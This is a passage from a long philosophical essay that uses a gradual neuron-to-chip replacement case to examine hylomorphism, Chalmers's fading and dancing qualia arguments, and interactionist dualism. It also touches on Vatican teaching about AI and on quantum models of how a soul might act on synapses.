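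The argument doesn't settle what happens if the surgeon replaces one neuron at a time. Nobody could exist as a single neuron, so the surgeon never removes a part that Vera could have gone with. Tollefsen also thinks that a brain can lose a lot of tissue and still be a brain. A patient who has had a hemisphere removed keeps the deep structures and the brain stem, and Tollefsen regards what remains as a smaller brain. So Vera survives the first few chips. Whether she survives the rest depends on whether the chips become part of her brain. If they do, she still has her brain, now made of a different material. Otherwise, her brain shrinks until too little is left to count as one, and she is gone, though it is hard to say at which chip.

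An Aristotelian might reject the opening step even in the sudden case. If Vera is an animal, it isn't obvious that she goes where her brain goes, any more than she goes where her liver goes. Tollefsen also believes that we are animals, and he admits that his claims create difficulties for that view. He says that until recently these claims would have put him well outside the Thomist mainstream.

Many writers on brain death have a different reason for treating the brain as special: it coordinates all the other organs. Melissa Moschella argues that an organism must direct itself, so the coordination has to come from within. A substitute for the brain would then seem to be external. But the chips are in the skull, so "within" must mean more than "inside the skull". If it means "belonging to the organism", the argument assumes that the chips don't belong, which is what it was supposed to show.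 Tollefsen has a similar worry about using the brain's coordinating role to decide whether a body without a working brain is still an organism.

A tree can take in a grafted branch even though it has no brain. This counts against another reason one might give for treating the brain differently from the heart, that a body needs its brain to take in a new organ and so cannot take in a new brain once the old one is gone.

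### What might be left on the table

Vera's case differs from brain death because the chips keep her breathing steady and her organs working together. Still, the positions that philosophers and doctors take on brain death suggest what a hylomorphist might say about her. Tollefsen reports three of these positions besides his own.

Maureen Condic holds that a body without a working brain looks like an organism but is only a coordinated set of organic structures. If the same is true of Vera's body, the chips are coordinating a collection of living tissues, and there is no single living thing for a soul to be the form of. Patrick Lee and Germain Grisez allow that such a body may be an organism but deny that it is a human being, because it has no capacity for sentience. Vera's body would then have a soul of a lower kind, like a plant's, unless the chips gave it sentience, and whether they do is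 the point in dispute.

Alan Shewmon thinks that the body may still be the same human being. If so, Vera's soul never left and is still the form of her heart, her skin and everything else around the chips. If chips can't be organs of sense, she is alive and still Vera but feels nothing, even when she says she has a headache. The soul-loss objection was supposed to show that the mind is lost because the soul leaves, but in this case Vera stops feeling even though her soul has stayed.

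Feeling could also remain after the human soul has gone. Church Life Journal's *What Will a Future with Androids Among Us Look Like?*, a Catholic essay, denies that androids will be conscious, but their lack of immaterial souls is not the only reason it gives. The essay says that gorillas also lack immaterial souls, but that there is no reason to doubt they are conscious, since their brains and bodies are rather like ours. On this view, a headache doesn't require the kind of soul that Aquinas thought could survive death. So a hylomorphist who wants to conclude that nobody feels Vera's headache should argue that chips can't be living organs of sensation, not just that her immaterial soul has gone.

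### How would anyone tell?

Cutter doubts a life requirement because of what "alive" could mean. If aliens made of unfamiliar stuff could be alive, life can't require carbon or DNA. It must involve more abstract functions, such as reproduction, metabolism, self-regulation and growth. A future machine might perform versions of all of these, for example by copying its code with small mutations, taking in energy and spreading onto new hardware.

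If being alive just means performing enough of these functions, then whether such a machine is alive may depend on where we draw the line, as it arguably does with viruses. Whether the machine has a soul presumably doesn't depend on where we draw a line, so life in this sense looks like the wrong condition for having one. If life is instead something deeper and the functions are only signs of it, then a machine that shows the signs might well be alive in this deeper sense, and nobody could be confident that it wasn't.

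He says much the same about purposes. A heart is for pumping blood whether or not anyone intended it, whereas a thermostat seems to get its purpose from its makers. Some Aristotelians may say that only things with purposes of their own have souls, but an artificial origin doesn't rule out such purposes. If scientists made a dog in a laboratory solely because they wanted its ears to flop cutely, its ears would still be for hearing. Many philosophers think natural purposes come from natural selection, and programmers already use a kind of selection when they copy the best performers in a population of programs, with small changes, over many generations.

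Suppose that only an organism in the demanding sense, a whole that comes before its parts, can have a soul. Cutter's best point is that we would use the same evidence to decide whether a strange creature was such an organism as to decide whether it had a soul. We would check whether it behaved intelligently, whether its parts worked together towards goals, and whether it developed coherently in response to its surroundings. These signs would have made us suspect a soul anyway, so deciding whether the creature is an organism is just as hard as deciding whether it has a soul.

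This seems right about a machine built from scratch. In Vera's case, though, the hylomorphist has a good answer because she can ask about the part instead of the whole. A pathologist could check whether Vera's body feeds and repairs a given part, and being fed and repaired isn't a sign of intelligence or of anything else that would make us suspect a soul. The donor's hand passes this test. An ordinary chip fails it, however well it does its job. The comparison with the dog's ears doesn't support the chip's case either, because the ears grew as parts of a dog. An engineer gave the chip its purpose, and putting it inside Vera's head doesn't obviously make that purpose hers.

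But with this answer, the objection applies to lifeless devices rather than to silicon. If engineers made silicon cells that Vera's blood could feed and her body could rebuild, a hylomorphist would have little reason to reject them. A hylomorphist who rejected them because the material is unfamiliar would also have to rule out the aliens.

The hylomorphist also has to explain why only a living part can share in seeing. The comparison with pumping supports the claim that seeing has to be Vera's own act, but not the claim that whatever she sees with must be fed by her blood. For that, the hylomorphist relies on the larger theory that a single soul accounts for both life and thought, so that matter which doesn't share in Vera's life can't share in her sensations. Someone who accepts this theory has a reason to expect that ordinary chips would leave Vera unable to feel anything. Cutter doubts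 that anyone is entitled to be very confident in Aristotle's metaphysics of biology, and without that confidence the objection shows only that chips might have this effect.

### What the Vatican has said

*Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis, takes a recognisably hylomorphic view of human beings. It holds that spirit and matter form a single nature in a person, rather than two natures joined, and that the soul is not just an immaterial part inside the body. The Vatican says that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but can't think, and calls generative AI "a tool, not a person".

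Some of these claims are about present systems, such as the note's statement that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Others go further, such as a footnote saying that even a future system that seemed truly intelligent would still be only "functional in nature". The note also quotes the Book of Wisdom's statement that what a man makes with his hands is dead, but it does so to warn people against worshipping AI, not to work out which bodies can have souls. Its chapter on human intelligence describes the soul as something human beings have and doesn't address whether God might give one to a machine. A Catholic could reasonably infer from all this that he wouldn't, but the chapter doesn't say so.

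In the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, Leo denies that AI systems have experiences. Robert Long, in *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, reads this as a claim about the language models of 2026. He notes that in the preceding paragraph Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date and says that basic facts about how these systems work inside are still unknown. Long grants that Leo's sentence about computational systems and conscience would cover future machines too, but as he understands it, Catholics don't have to agree with everything in an encyclical.

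The 2025 note's claims about people are more relevant to Vera than either document's claims about AI. The note criticises transhumanists, who hope technology will free us from our biological limits, for treating the body as an obstacle rather than as part of the person. That might be a reason for Vera to refuse the operation if she wants it only to escape her biology, but it doesn't tell us who would wake up afterwards. The note also says that a person's dignity doesn't depend on what she can do, and that someone who is unconscious keeps all of it. So if Vera is still a living human being after the surgery but feels nothing, her doctors owe her everything they would owe any other unconscious patient, even while the chips produce her side of a conversation.

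## The argument that experience survives gradual replacement

Reductive functionalism gives dualists no reason to believe that Vera has a headache, because it starts from a definition they reject. It defines every experience as nothing more than a state with the right causes and effects. By that definition, Vera has a headache because her silicon brain has such a state. Dualists think a state could have all those causes and effects without anyone feeling pain.

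Chalmers can't argue this way, because he is a property dualist and rejects the definition too. He separates two questions about how experience depends on the physical world. The first is whether the physical facts guarantee experience in every possible world, or only through a law that could have been different, like the law of gravity. Materialists and property dualists disagree about that. The second is which physical properties matter: the brain's biochemistry, quantum effects, or the pattern of cause and effect among the brain's parts. His argument for organizational invariance addresses only the second question, so a dualist can accept the conclusion and remain a dualist.

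He assumes that experience depends on physical properties in some lawful way. A substance dualist can accept this if she thinks souls reliably unite with certain bodies, since experience would then follow the same regularity. Someone who thinks God decides each case freely may not accept it, and the argument will then be less persuasive to her.

### Getting past the stand-off

People who doubt that functional organization is enough for experience usually describe an outlandish system that has it, such as Block's nation of radio operators or Searle's water-pipes, and find it absurd that the system would feel anything. Chalmers replies that it ought to seem just as absurd that a hundred billion neurons feel something, and yet they do. Neither side can get much further by comparing intuitions about such systems, so he looks at the cases between a person and one of them.

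Others had imagined gradual replacement before Chalmers. Pylyshyn described chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, and predicted that you would probably "just keep right on speaking" as you do now. Savitt described a similar case in discussing Searle. Cuda (1985) also wrote against Searle in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, but he imagined a man called Fred whose neurons are replaced one at a time by homunculi, tiny people who do the neurons' jobs. Cuda set dualist criticisms aside and addressed only those who think the mind is physical but reject functionalism. Chalmers's version is more relevant to dualists because it doesn't require experience to be physical.

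### Joe at the basketball game

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", and this argument is known as the fading qualia argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person experiences nothing.
2. A series of small replacements, each preserving the functional organization, leads from the person to the isomorph.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either fade gradually or stop suddenly.
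4. It is very unlikely that experience would stop suddenly.
5. It is very unlikely that experience would fade while the organization stayed the same.
6. So it is very unlikely that the isomorph experiences nothing.

Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for a philosophy course, gives a shorter version of the argument: if isomorphs without experience are possible, then fading is possible; fading isn't possible; so isomorphs without experience aren't possible. This version is easier to remember, but it leaves step 4 implicit in the first premise, and a believer in souls is most likely to object to that step.

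Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans and the smell of junk food, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms, perhaps with a throbbing headache. Robot, his silicon isomorph, is at the far end of the series of replacements. It responds to the game as he does but, by assumption, experiences nothing. Chalmers asks what it is like to be the people in between.

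If experience stopped suddenly during the replacement, a single neuron could make the difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing. A surgeon could turn the experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip, and might even trace the change to a few molecules inside the neuron. Chalmers thinks any such point would be arbitrary (why at 50 percent neurons and not 25?) and that the laws of nature would need a kind of jump that we find nowhere else.

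Chalmers says that even in physical systems where a tiny change has an enormous effect, the effect is continuous, so there are intermediate cases with intermediate values. If experience worked like this, it would fade over a short stretch of the series, and he thinks he has a separate argument against fading. Several philosophers dispute his treatment of sudden loss, and a dualist who thinks the soul has no parts has her own reasons to dispute it.

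Suppose, then, that experience fades. Joe is halfway through the series. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink, and many of the shades that Chalmers can tell apart look the same to him. Joe experiences the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and a throbbing headache as the mildest twinge. The loss of distinctions matters as much as the loss of brightness, because if all the distinctions vanished together, that would be another sudden loss.

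Joe can't say any of this, because he is Chalmers's functional isomorph. He shouts about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise just as Chalmers would. If judging is a functional process in the brain, he also sincerely judges that the uniforms look bright to him. He is conscious and his reasoning is sound, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because in every known case, conscious beings can generally judge their own experience correctly when they are rational and paying attention.

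Experience does fade when we fall asleep, and presumably it gets fainter if we trace our ancestry back far enough. In these cases, though, what the creature can do changes as well. A drowsy person doesn't usually insist that she is wide awake, and a dog with a poorer experience of colour is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe can still tell apart every shade that Chalmers can. People with blindness denial, who can't see but believe that they can, are more like Joe, but Chalmers says that, unlike Joe, they have an impaired ability to form beliefs. Block doubts that Joe is unimpaired.

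If the argument works, Vera feels her headache as sharply halfway through her surgery as she did before it, and the same is true at every other stage, including the end.

### Not a slippery slope

The argument is easy to confuse with a worse one that relies on induction. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which defends a non-physicalist view of the mind, presents the functionalist's case in this form. Replacing one neuron makes a negligible change, so the person's experience stays the same. Repeating this until no neurons remain must therefore produce a conscious silicon brain.

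Anyone can resist that reasoning, because it has the same form as an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. A dualist could say that negligible changes likewise add up until Vera's mind is gone.

Chalmers never assumes that one more chip can't make the difference between some experience and none. As Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out, Chalmers allows for the sake of argument that experience might dwindle until a single replacement removed the last faint trace. He rejects that possibility because of what it implies about people like Joe, long before the last trace goes. So it isn't enough for a dualist to say that there are borderline cases. She has to say what the people in the middle are experiencing. (Mogensen thinks there is an answer that avoids both fading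 and sudden loss, on which it becomes indeterminate whether they are experiencing anything.)

The argument also covers systems that aren't made of silicon. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons one by one with homunculi, or with normal-sized people using radios, until the result is much like Block's nation. The workers can then take over one another's tasks and keep written records, until one person does everything with a great many pieces of paper. Chalmers concludes that if the organization survives, so does the experience, though it doesn't belong to the person with the paper.

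Some dualists will think this proves too much and might appeal to Cutter's rule that nothing with a soul can have a part with a soul. But under that rule, replacing one neuron with a radio operator would leave Vera without a soul, just as the technician did when he filled in for a chip. If her experience depends on her soul, it stops at that point, with all her other neurons still in place. A dualist who accepts the rule therefore already believes that experience can be lost suddenly, and can't reject such a loss as incredible when the replacement is a chip.

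### Red, blue and a switch

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that the isomorph experiences something. Perhaps the uniforms that look red to Chalmers look blue to Robot. Intermediate cases don't cause the same trouble here, because someone in the middle who sees purple isn't badly wrong about his experience if he can experience as many differences as he claims to, and as vividly. He uses the word "red" for an experience that other people don't have when they look at red things.

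Chalmers answers with a second argument, which he calls dancing qualia. Suppose that he sees red where his silicon isomorph sees blue, and that silicon replaces his brain a tenth at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of the ten steps must make a noticeable difference to the experience. For simplicity, suppose that the first step makes the whole difference. Bill, who has silicon in place of a tenth of Chalmers's neurons, then sees blue.

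Now a surgeon puts a copy of Bill's silicon circuit into Chalmers's head as a backup. It receives the same inputs as the neurons it could replace, so it stays in step with them, and a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. While the neurons are in control, Chalmers looks at an apple on his desk and sees red. When he flips the switch, he becomes just like Bill, apart from some idle neurons, and sees the apple as blue. Each time he flips it again, the apple's colour changes for him.

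But he won't notice, because both circuits affect the rest of his brain in the same way, so he isn't disposed to gasp or even to pause. Chalmers thinks it is even harder to believe that his experience could change completely while he stares at the apple, without his noticing, than to believe Joe's predicament. The argument also works against the possibility of an isomorph that experiences nothing, since switching circuits somewhere in the series would then make his experience of the apple go from vivid to dull and back without his noticing.

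The circuit is limited to a tenth of the brain so that the same person is there before and after the switch. If it made up half the brain, someone could reasonably say that flipping the switch creates a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice a change from what someone else had been seeing. Chalmers thinks that he could perhaps go as high as 20 or 25 percent. Smaller circuits require more steps, though, and unnoticed differences can add up. If *d* is the largest difference that a person can fail to notice, ten steps can add up to a difference of 10*d*, compared with 4*d* for four steps. The argument therefore can't exclude a very mild difference, such as one between two similar shades of dark red. Chalmers doesn't think this matters much, partly because colour experience probably depends on a small part of the brain that a surgeon could replace all at once.

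Chalmers also argues that anyone who allows such switches should worry about their own brain, whose molecules are constantly changing. Evolution gives us reason to expect the brain's functions to stay fairly stable, but no reason to expect the same of properties that make no difference to function. If experience depended on those properties, the colours we experience might be constantly changing too. He sees no principled reason to think that a change from neurons to silicon would matter when changes within neurons don't.

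Hylomorphists can say that the ordinary turnover of molecules in a neuron is harmless without saying the same of replacing the neuron with a chip, because on their view the new molecules become part of a living body and the chip doesn't. This answers the charge that they have drawn the line arbitrarily, though it doesn't make it any easier to believe that someone's experience of an apple's colour could change without their noticing.

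Other objections concern whether the person would notice a change in experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, pictures introspection as a module near the front of the brain that takes its input from the visual cortex at the back. He sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real change in experience if a surgeon changed the back of the brain but kept the module's input exactly the same.

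Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, makes almost the opposite objection, that the person might notice something after all. If brains are partly random, the two circuits may drift into different states. Each might produce normal signals, yet switching between them could produce a sequence that neither would produce alone, much as a film looks wrong if its frames alternate between two slightly different takes. This could spoil the experiment, but it doesn't support the view that silicon changes experience, because the person would be noticing a mismatch between the two sets of signals, which could happen just as easily if both circuits were made of neurons.

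In 1995 Chalmers found the dancing argument more convincing than the fading argument. According to Mogensen, he had changed his mind by 2010 and now considers the fading argument stronger. The fading argument also challenges the soul-loss objection more directly, since people who think Vera's soul would leave usually expect her to feel nothing, not to see red things as blue.

### How much the argument claims

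Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved organizational invariance, and he points out that nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that only one being is conscious. He compares his cases to Schrödinger's cat, which didn't settle how to interpret quantum mechanics but raised a problem that every interpretation has to address. An opponent can still believe that silicon would end experience, but she has to accept either a sudden loss of experience or people like Joe, and he thinks these consequences are harder to accept than she expected.

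Suppose a dualist thinks there is a 0.75 chance that Vera would feel nothing after the surgery. If fading and sudden loss are the only ways for that to happen, the dualist's credences in the two must add up to 0.75. After thinking about Joe, she might give fading only 0.05, which leaves 0.7 for sudden loss. If she finds that too high and won't go above 0.1, she must lower her original 0.75 to 0.15. But she could equally keep the 0.75 and conclude that sudden loss is much more likely than it looked. The argument requires only that these credences fit together. Which of them she should change depends on how strong her original reasons for expecting soul loss were.

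The argument is compatible with Chalmers's concession that an unconscious isomorph involves no contradiction. He thinks fading and dancing experiences are bizarre but coherent. Even if they were contradictory, it might follow at most that *if* one system with a given organization has an experience, every other system with that organization has it too. To conclude that all such systems must be conscious, we would also need to know that at least one is, and we know that only because we happen to be conscious ourselves. Because the argument doesn't show that a brain like ours had to produce experience, Chalmers concludes only that nonreductive functionalism is true.

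### Could anyone make the chips?

By assumption, Vera's chips do everything that her neurons did, but Rosa Cao doubts that any chip could. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she argues that what a thing does limits what it can be made of, and that neurons do a great deal besides firing. The brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, for example, but the laws of nature probably still rule out a green brain that works just as well, because plausibly no green materials could do everything that the brain's own materials do.

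Silicon faces a similar difficulty. A chip must reproduce the changes a neuron makes to itself, because these alter how it responds later. The chip must also match the neuron's timing and account for the surrounding glial cells, which help to regulate its connections. A computer inside the chip could try to simulate all this chemistry, but Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation. An isomorph in Chalmers's sense must also behave like the original in any situation, so if Vera drinks a cup of coffee, her chips must respond to the caffeine as her neurons would have.

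Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, find this case convincing. They add that a neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels with varying sensitivity to different chemicals, and that small differences in the length of its branches affect when signals arrive. They conclude that a perfect replacement for a neuron would probably have to be another biological neuron. But they don't think this shows that consciousness needs our kind of biology. Assuming that the mind is physical, they argue that the universe has probably produced many intelligent species with different chemistries, and that we would be suspiciously lucky if only ours supported consciousness. The two disagree about whether this should make us more open to consciousness in computer chips.

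None of this contradicts organizational invariance, which applies only to systems that share an organization. Mogensen notes that it could be true even if only neurons and their supporting cells could have a brain's organization. Cao says her own arguments are compatible with it. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, is less sympathetic to the view behind the principle, since he looks for the basis of experience in thinking that is bound up with a living creature's metabolism. But if metabolism affects how the brain works, a chip without metabolism isn't an isomorph, so the principle doesn't cover it.

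*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two views. Some people who stress biology doubt that computers could ever match what a conscious animal does. Others hold that a computer could match it in broad terms and still lack consciousness because it is made of the wrong stuff. Chalmers's argument does not address the first view, and it challenges the second only if the match extends to the fine details.

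Chalmers expected some of these worries. We already have artificial arms and legs, he says, and nothing seems to make an artificial neuron impossible in principle. A lack of room in the skull for the chips would be a technical problem with no obvious bearing on consciousness. He argues that gradual replacement must be possible between *some* pairs of systems, and that it would be odd if organizational invariance held only for those. If silicon couldn't do a neuron's job at all, silicon isomorphs would be impossible and the principle would not apply to them.

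That last reply protects the principle, but it doesn't help Vera decide whether to have the operation. If no chip can do exactly what her neurons do, she can't use Chalmers's argument to predict what she would feel afterwards. It would be sensible for her to ask how closely the chips match her neurons before asking about her soul.

### Where a substance dualist can object

Everyone faces Cao's obstacles, but an interactionist has a further reason to doubt that a chip could match a neuron, since Vera's soul may have been acting on the neuron. Chalmers would reply that if the chips don't match, the new brain isn't an isomorph. He says the same about Searle's suggestion that the patient might slowly become paralysed. So this dualist can accept organizational invariance and still expect the surgery to fail. But she is then denying that the original story, in which Vera talks and acts just as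 before, could happen, rather than disputing what it would show.

A dualist who accepts the original story can object to step 4 instead. Chalmers finds sudden loss incredible because he expects a law linking experience to physical organization to work smoothly, as other basic laws do. A dualist who thinks experience requires a soul, and that a soul is either united with a body or not, has less reason to expect a smooth law, but she still has to explain why the union would end at one chip and not the one before.

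Chalmers himself leaves dualists the remaining opening. Searle had suggested that a patient might realize she was going blind while her mouth went on describing what was in front of her. Chalmers answers that her brain could not form this new belief, because it is working exactly as before, and beliefs must show up somewhere in how a system works "unless one is a dualist of a very strong variety". He makes a similar exception for the switch, where he says there is no room for the person to notice the colours changing, except in "an accompanying Cartesian disembodied mind".

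Both exceptions fit substance dualism fairly well. If Vera forms beliefs in her soul, she might notice her headache fading even though nothing in her brain registered the change. Unlike Joe, she wouldn't be wrong about her own experience, so step 5 would lose its main support. But her soul would have to be able to form a belief that leaves no trace in her brain, and many substance dualists think that a soul joined to a body needs the brain's help to think. The soul would also have to be unable to make her say what it has noticed, or she would warn the surgeon.

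## Can a chip replace a neuron on which a soul acts?

If Vera's soul was acting on her neurons, chips that copy only the neurons' physical workings won't make her new brain a functional isomorph of the old one, so Chalmers's argument won't apply to it. Suppose a neuron's output is f(P, S), where P is all the physical influences on the neuron and S is whatever the soul does to it. The surgeon's chip computes some function of P alone. That function can match f only if S never affects the output, and interactionists think it sometimes does.

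It doesn't matter here whether the soul counts as part of the system. If it is a component, the surgeon has cut its connections to the rest. If it is outside the system, its influence is an input that the neurons responded to and the chips don't.

### A neuron that follows a choice

Here is an invented example. One of Vera's neurons helps to raise her hand. Its physical inputs are the same on every occasion, but it fires with probability 0.9 when her soul chooses to raise the hand and 0.1 when it doesn't. The two choices are equally frequent, so the neuron fires half the time overall:

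0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A surgeon who only counted the firings might conclude that the neuron fired at random and replace it with a chip that fires with probability 0.5. In 100 trials, with Vera choosing to act in 50, the neuron would fire about 45 times when she chose to act and 5 times when she didn't. The chip would fire about 25 times in each case, so it would match the neuron's average firing rate but would no longer depend on her choice.

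Suppose that a majority of three neurons like this one determines whether the hand goes up, and that each responds to the choice independently. With all three in place, the hand does what Vera chose about 97 percent of the time. Replacing one neuron with a random chip lowers this to 90 percent, replacing two lowers it to 70 percent, and replacing all three lowers it to 50 percent, where her choices no longer affect her hand.

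Vera's loss is gradual, but anyone watching would see that something was wrong with her hand. Chalmers's Joe, by contrast, behaves normally while his experience fades. Chalmers's argument against fading depends on the patient's functioning staying the same, so it doesn't apply to Vera.

### Descartes and the talking machine

In this example the soul controls a hand. Descartes thought a soul's absence would show most clearly in conversation. Descartes, in *Discourse on the method*, imagined that God had made a body just like ours and given it no rational soul. He thought that such a body would still work and move, like the watch to which he later compared living bodies. (He mentions severed heads that go on biting the earth.) If someone built a mechanical ape with the right organs, he thought we could never tell it from a real one. But he thought that a mechanical human being would give itself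 away in two ways:

- It could not converse. An inventor might make a machine that asks what you want if you touch it in one place and cries out in pain if you touch it in another. But the machine could not keep rearranging its words to suit whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do.
- It would fail at unfamiliar tasks, even if it did some things better than we do. Reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its organs for each particular action. Descartes thought that no machine could contain enough of these arrangements to cope with everything that happens in a life.

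He called this "morally impossible", meaning impossible for practical purposes. If he was right, Vera's family would soon notice a difference, because a silicon brain without a soul might keep her breathing and make her say "ouch", but it couldn't keep up a conversation. She could go on talking as before, as in the original story, only if a soul was still acting on her brain.

The weak point in Descartes's argument is his claim that a machine needs a separate arrangement for every action. In a computer, the same circuits do different things when they run different programs. Language systems now give apt replies to remarks that nobody prepared them for, so unless these systems have souls, flexible conversation doesn't require one.

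This doesn't refute interactionism, because souls may direct human speech even if other things can speak without them. Similarly, a pocket calculator can add without a mind, but that doesn't show that people add without using theirs. Still, Descartes's tests would have given interactionists an obvious sign of a missing soul. Without those tests, an interactionist has to look for the soul's influence inside the brain.

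### The chance of a signal

At a chemical synapse, one neuron signals to another by releasing a transmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap between them. An impulse that reaches the synapse often fails to release any. In *Quantum aspects of brain activity and the role of consciousness* (1992), the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who was a dualist, proposed a quantum mechanical model of this release. In their model, a mental intention takes effect in the brain by briefly raising the probability of release.

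The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004), revised in 2024, calls this probably the most concrete suggestion of how present quantum mechanics could play a role in brain processes. In the model, the trigger for release is a tunnelling event, in which something passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. For quantum effects to outweigh the jostling caused by heat, whatever tunnels must have an effective mass less than ten times that of an electron. The event takes no more than about a trillionth of a second, and processes in the cell take at least a thousand times longer, so Beck and Eccles could treat the two separately. The model gives release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, which agrees with observation.

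That agreement supports at most the claim about tunnelling. A brain with no soul could have exactly the same trigger, and according to the encyclopedia, Beck and Eccles give no further justification for claiming that an intention changes its probability. An argument from the physicist Henry Stapp, which Closer to Truth summarises, has the same gap. Calcium ions set off the release after passing through a channel so narrow that the quantum wave describing an ion's position spreads out until it is much larger than the trigger site. Physics must therefore allow both that the ion hits the site and that it misses, but this gives no reason to think that a mind chooses between the two outcomes.

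Another difficulty is that a decision involves more than one synapse. Mental states seem to correspond to the activity of groups of several thousand neurons, and the physicist Klaus Hepp objected that independent random events at single synapses would most plausibly just make the network noisy. To raise Vera's hand, her soul would have to increase the probability of release at many of the right synapses at the right moment. Beck later suggested some ways such random events could produce order, but according to the encyclopedia, the problem is unsolved.

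Matthew Fisher has since proposed that the nuclear spins in certain calcium phosphate molecules might be entangled, so that neurotransmitter release in one neuron could be linked to release in others. Researchers could test this by replacing the calcium with different isotopes of lithium, which should change how long the entanglement lasts. If Fisher is right, he may have an answer to Hepp. But the link he describes is physical, and it would coordinate the neurons just as well without a soul.

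### Is the brain causally closed?

Cutter illustrates the difference between interactionism and causal closure with an imaginary demon who knows the complete physical state of Vera's brain and all the laws that govern matter when no soul is acting on it. If interactionism is true, her brain will sometimes do things the demon didn't expect, whereas if causal closure is true, the demon can predict everything her brain does except chance events, for which the demon could give only the odds.

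A traditional worry about interactionism is that a soul would have to add energy to the brain to move anything. In *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex*, Eccles quotes the physicist Henry Margenau, who compared the mind to a probability field and held that it could act on the brain without supplying energy. This may answer the worry about energy, but it doesn't reconcile the soul's influence with physics, because quantum theory gives the statistics of events even though it leaves individual events open.

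Suppose that quantum theory gives a certain synapse a release probability of 0.3, and that Vera's soul raises this to 0.5 whenever she tries to concentrate. Then 1,000 impulses that arrive while she is trying should produce about 500 releases instead of 300. Chance alone would rarely move the total more than 40 away from 300, so anyone able to count the releases would see that something was wrong with the theory. Stapp accepted a consequence of this kind in 2015, when he proposed that individual quantum events aren't really random because the values in observers' minds bias them.

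The soul's influence would not show up in a neuron's average firing rate if its choices matched the physical probabilities. Suppose physics gives Vera's hand neuron a probability of 0.5 of firing. If she chooses to raise her hand exactly half the time, the neuron's total for the day will look normal. But if someone asks her to raise her hand 100 times and she chooses to do so every time, the neuron will fire about 90 times instead of the 50 expected from physics. To keep the totals normal in every situation, her soul would have to refuse each kind of request as often as it agreed, and it would be hard to call that choosing for reasons.

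Cutter points out that no one has identified a specific event in the nervous system where neurons clearly depart from what physical causes would lead us to expect. Interactionists rely instead on a philosophical argument. Its premises are that people have irreducible mental states, that these states affect what people do, and that the effects don't already have sufficient physical causes. Interactionists conclude that some events in the brain lack sufficient physical causes. Epiphenomenalists reject the second premise.

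How much the lack of anomalies supports closure depends on how likely we were to have noticed one. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in the soul's influence. If she thinks researchers had a one in ten chance of finding such an influence by now, she should lower her credence to about 0.47. If she thinks the chance was nine in ten, she should lower it to about 0.09. To detect an influence on a synapse, a researcher would need to know the release probability that physics predicts there and then count the releases while the person was making choices. That sounds very hard, so if the influence is small, I expect one in ten is nearer the truth. But small influences at individual synapses would need a lot of coordination to raise a hand, which raises Hepp's problem again.

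Some people also appeal to the success of physics everywhere else. Cutter replies that an interactionist already thinks bodies with souls are exceptions, so evidence about rocks and planets won't do much to persuade her. The reply is fair, but it would be stronger if the interactionist had an independent reason to expect an exception in neurons.

There is also a direct argument against closure. The encyclopedia reports, citing Hans Primas, that the fundamental laws of physics never predict anything by themselves, because someone must also supply the initial and boundary conditions. This is true, but it doesn't seem to count against closure, because those conditions can be physical too. To predict where a billiard ball will go, we need to know where it started as well as the laws of motion, but where it started is a physical fact, so no non-physical cause is needed. Quantum chance doesn't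 refute closure either, since closure requires only that if a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. A release that just happens has no sufficient cause of any kind. It would violate closure only if a soul caused it.

### Three kinds of chip

If interactionism is true, Vera's prospects depend on what sort of chip the surgeon uses:

- A **sealed chip** responds only to physical influences, and the soul can't change its output.
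- A **predicting chip** is also closed to the soul, but it computes what the soul would have done and acts accordingly.
- An **open chip** lets the soul change its output, as the neuron did.

A soul probably couldn't change what an ordinary digital chip computes. *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023) argues that engineers design and verify processors so that their physical states evolve exactly as a computational theory describes. Engineers treat any departure as a fault and design the chip to prevent or suppress it. So if consciousness changes how a conscious system's states evolve, and an AI system would need such changes in its computation to be conscious, then AI systems running on these processors can't be conscious.

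To help Vera raise her hand by acting on a chip, a soul would have to change the chip's computation, because the chip's effect on her other neurons depends on its output. A soul might alter something in the chip without ever turning a one into a zero, and this would still be an effect on matter, but it wouldn't change what those neurons do.

Cutter considers a related argument, that a computer under a soul's influence would crash. He replies that only random interference would be likely to cause a crash, whereas a soul would push the machine towards order and rational behaviour. This answers the worry about crashing, but a machine that suppresses deviations suppresses the helpful ones too. If a chip does each calculation three times and takes the majority answer, a soul would have to change two of the answers at once to affect the result. An influence as slight as the one Beck and Eccles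 had in mind would probably make no difference to such a chip.

With sealed chips, then, the interactionist should expect Vera's behaviour to change. She might move at random, like the hand in the example, or not move at all. Because her functional organization has changed, the functionalist argument does not apply to her, but it is not refuted either.

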